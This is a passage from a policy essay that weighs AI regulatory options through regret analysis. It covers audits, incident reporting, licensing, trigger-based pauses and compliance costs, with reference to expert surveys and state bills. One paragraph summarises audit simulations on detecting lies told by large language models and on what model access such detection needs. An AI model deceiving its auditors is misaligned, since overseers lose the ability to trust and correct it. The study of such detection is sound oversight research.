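| Bar on new rules | below 0.5% | below 0.5% | below 0.9% | no | no | no |

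The first seven ratings also involve a judgement about how much risk each measure removes. For most of them, the required share is so small that the judgement doesn't have to be precise. The last three ratings assume that restrictions work. If a rival might make the restrictions useless, maximin favours no new rules, as before.

The measures that do well tend to be useful for more than one reason. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, looked for policies that could satisfy both people who fear an AI catastrophe and people who care more about present harms such as surveillance and bad working conditions. They chose government expertise, better measurement, independent audits, incident tracking, disclosure and clear liability. Someone who thinks extinction by AI is a fantasy can still want all of these. For example, an audit can catch discrimination,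 and that benefit doesn't shrink as *p* falls.

But the same audit may not serve both purposes equally well. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit, varying how much of a model's inner workings the auditor could see, how many questions it could ask and how much computing capacity it had. More questions and computing capacity helped more than deeper access to the inner workings when auditors measured whether a model treated two groups differently. Access to the inner workings was decisive for catching a developer who passed off a model's answer to one question as its answer to another. To detect lies by four large language models, auditors needed some access to the models' internal activity, but deeper access added little.

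Money therefore can't always make up for a lack of access. The only outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how little access a company may allow. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. An audit law that lets the company set these terms may produce much less information than one would expect from its budget.

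Experts also disagree about audits. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures and four kinds of risk, including biological weapons and damage to critical infrastructure. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% agreed that incident reporting and sharing security information would effectively reduce it, and 62% to 87% said the same of independent audits before release. But the 24 experts in RAND's study put mandatory audits among the least promising options.

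Uuk and colleagues told experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators oversaw it. In RAND's survey, experts judged whether measures were desirable and feasible in the United States. Audits may well work if governments do them properly, but it is far from certain that they will. Uuk and colleagues' survey also had few participants from industry. It counted how many experts expected a measure to help, not how much risk they thought it would remove, so even 91 per cent agreement is compatible with a very small effect.

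### Is this enough if the pessimists are right?

A pessimist could accept the table and still think that governments are about to do far too little. In the high case, the no-regret package of light measures leaves society 121 units worse off than a pause would, and making the package cheaper barely reduces that regret. To bring it down to 20 units, the same as licensing, the package would have to remove more than 53% of the risk instead of 20%.

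Four of the seven measures (incident reporting, testing, research and audits) mainly produce information, which is of little use to a government with no legal power to stop a dangerous release.

This is a good argument against relying on the package of cheap measures alone, but not against adopting it. Suppose the package removes a fifth of whatever risk remains after other policies. Adding it to licensing raises the high-case payoff from −40 to about −16, slightly better than the −20 from the long pause alone. The pessimist should therefore want both the package and stricter rules, so the disagreement is about the stricter rules.

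### Could light rules take the place of strict ones?

The pessimist's worry is more serious if passing light rules makes strict ones less likely. Politicians can then claim to have dealt with AI, and voters may lose interest.

In the worked example, light measures that make licensing less likely do net harm only if licensing had a decent chance of passing without them. In the high case, light measures are 59 units better than nothing, and licensing is 101 units better than light measures. If licensing had a 50% chance without light measures, they would have to reduce that chance below about 21% to leave society worse off. If it had an 80% chance, a fall to below about 68% would be enough. If it had less than a 37% chance, light measures couldn't do net harm even by reducing that chance to zero. In the low and middle cases, displacing licensing would be an improvement.

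RAND's experts doubted that comprehensive federal measures would pass soon, which suggests that displacement shouldn't be the main worry at the federal level. But the incidents of 2026 may have made stricter rules more likely.

According to the law firm ZwillGen, California's SB 53 left out several requirements of its predecessor, SB 1047, including annual audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the ability to shut a model down completely. The August 2025 draft of SB 53 still required yearly audits from 2030. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which reviews legislation up to June 2026, finds the same pattern across the states: the strictest bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. We would expect this pattern if modest laws displaced stricter ones, but also if the strict bills never had enough support. SB 53 can't have displaced SB 1047,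 which the governor had already vetoed, but it may have reduced the pressure for another attempt.

Bundling the testing centre with other measures is a clearer danger. Roll Call describes a bipartisan draft that would write the federal testing centre into law and add safety provisions for leading models, but would also override many state AI laws. If the safety provisions were weak, states could lose the power to pass stricter rules and get only fairly light federal ones in return. The deal as a whole may therefore not be low-regret, even though the testing centre is.

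### Can a package start light and tighten later?

One reply to both objections is to write the stricter step into the law from the start. Suppose a government adopts light measures now and commits to a long pause if a predefined signal shows that the high case is true. Some of the risk will come before the switch, and the signal might never appear, or the government might ignore it. The table gives the average regret in the high case, counting the full cost of the pause even though it starts later.

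| Chance that the switch happens | 5% of the risk falls before it | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.5 | 22 | 43 |
| 90% | 22.5 | 31.9 | 50.8 |
| 50% | 66.3 | 71.5 | 82 |

These are large improvements on 121, but licensing's regret is only 20. The package beats licensing only if the switch comes early and is almost certain to happen. If 5% of the risk falls before the switch, the government has to follow through at least 92% of the time for the package to have lower regret. False alarms do less damage, because in the low case the package would have to cause a needless pause about one time in five to be roughly as bad as licensing.

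Good signals are hard to define. California's definition of a critical incident did not cover the Hugging Face breach, so a pause tied to that definition would not have been triggered. Mengesha warns that false alarms make a trigger less credible and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. Monitoring needs steady funding and skilled staff, or it gets reduced to occasional check-ins. Companies may resist precise triggers because vague ones leave them more room to bargain.

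He also gives a reason to settle the triggers in advance. In experiments modelled on climate change, groups must contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. When players don't know where the danger threshold lies, cooperation collapses, even among people who want it to succeed, because nobody trusts the others to pay. AI companies and governments could face the same problem. If they made public commitments, each would at least know what the others planned to do. The International Health Regulations work partly this way, by requiring countries to report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time.

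Firm triggers have some expert support. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, 51% to 78% of respondents, depending on the risk, agreed that red lines set by an outside body, with an immediate halt if a model crossed them, would be effective. A government that doubts it would obey its own trigger could start with licensing and relax it later, provided it can repeal the rules.

### Is "no-regret" just a label?

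Sceptics of regulation object that advocates call a measure "no-regret" after leaving out most of its costs. Official estimates of paperwork are indeed unreliable. Rinehart cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review of 200 federal estimates, which found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. He also asked three AI models to play compliance officers. Their first-year estimates for the Biden reporting rule ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours, compared with the official 333. This is a rough check at best, but it doesn't suggest that the official figure was wrong by a factor of a hundred.

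In the middle case, the no-regret package prevents 6 units of expected loss, so it would still be worthwhile if its costs were almost 60 times those in the table. In the low case, it prevents only 0.2 units, and doubling the costs would cancel the whole benefit. Hidden costs could easily make the package low-regret rather than no-regret.

The number of companies a rule covers probably matters more than errors in the estimated hours. California's privacy rules on risk assessments and automated decisions could apply to more than 52,000 businesses. Rinehart's preferred cost estimates for the two rules total $39 billion to $61 billion over ten years, or 1.3 to 2.1 units. Depending on how many companies it covers, a requirement to assess risks can cost almost nothing or more than all the light measures in the worked example.

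Some disputed costs aren't financial. To justify cutting the cybersecurity agency's budget, the White House budget office said the agency had focused more on censorship than on protecting critical systems. Whether or not that is fair, people who believe it won't see a bigger budget for the agency as harmless.

A measure can also earn the label without having any benefits. A useless programme that cost $1 billion a year would lose only about 0.34 units, so it would easily pass the 20-unit standard for robust decision-making. Advocates should therefore say how much risk they expect a measure to remove, and apply the same standard to proposals they dislike. A one-year ban on new rules would also pass the 20-unit standard, as long as less than about 7% of the risk fell in that year and the government could act promptly afterwards.
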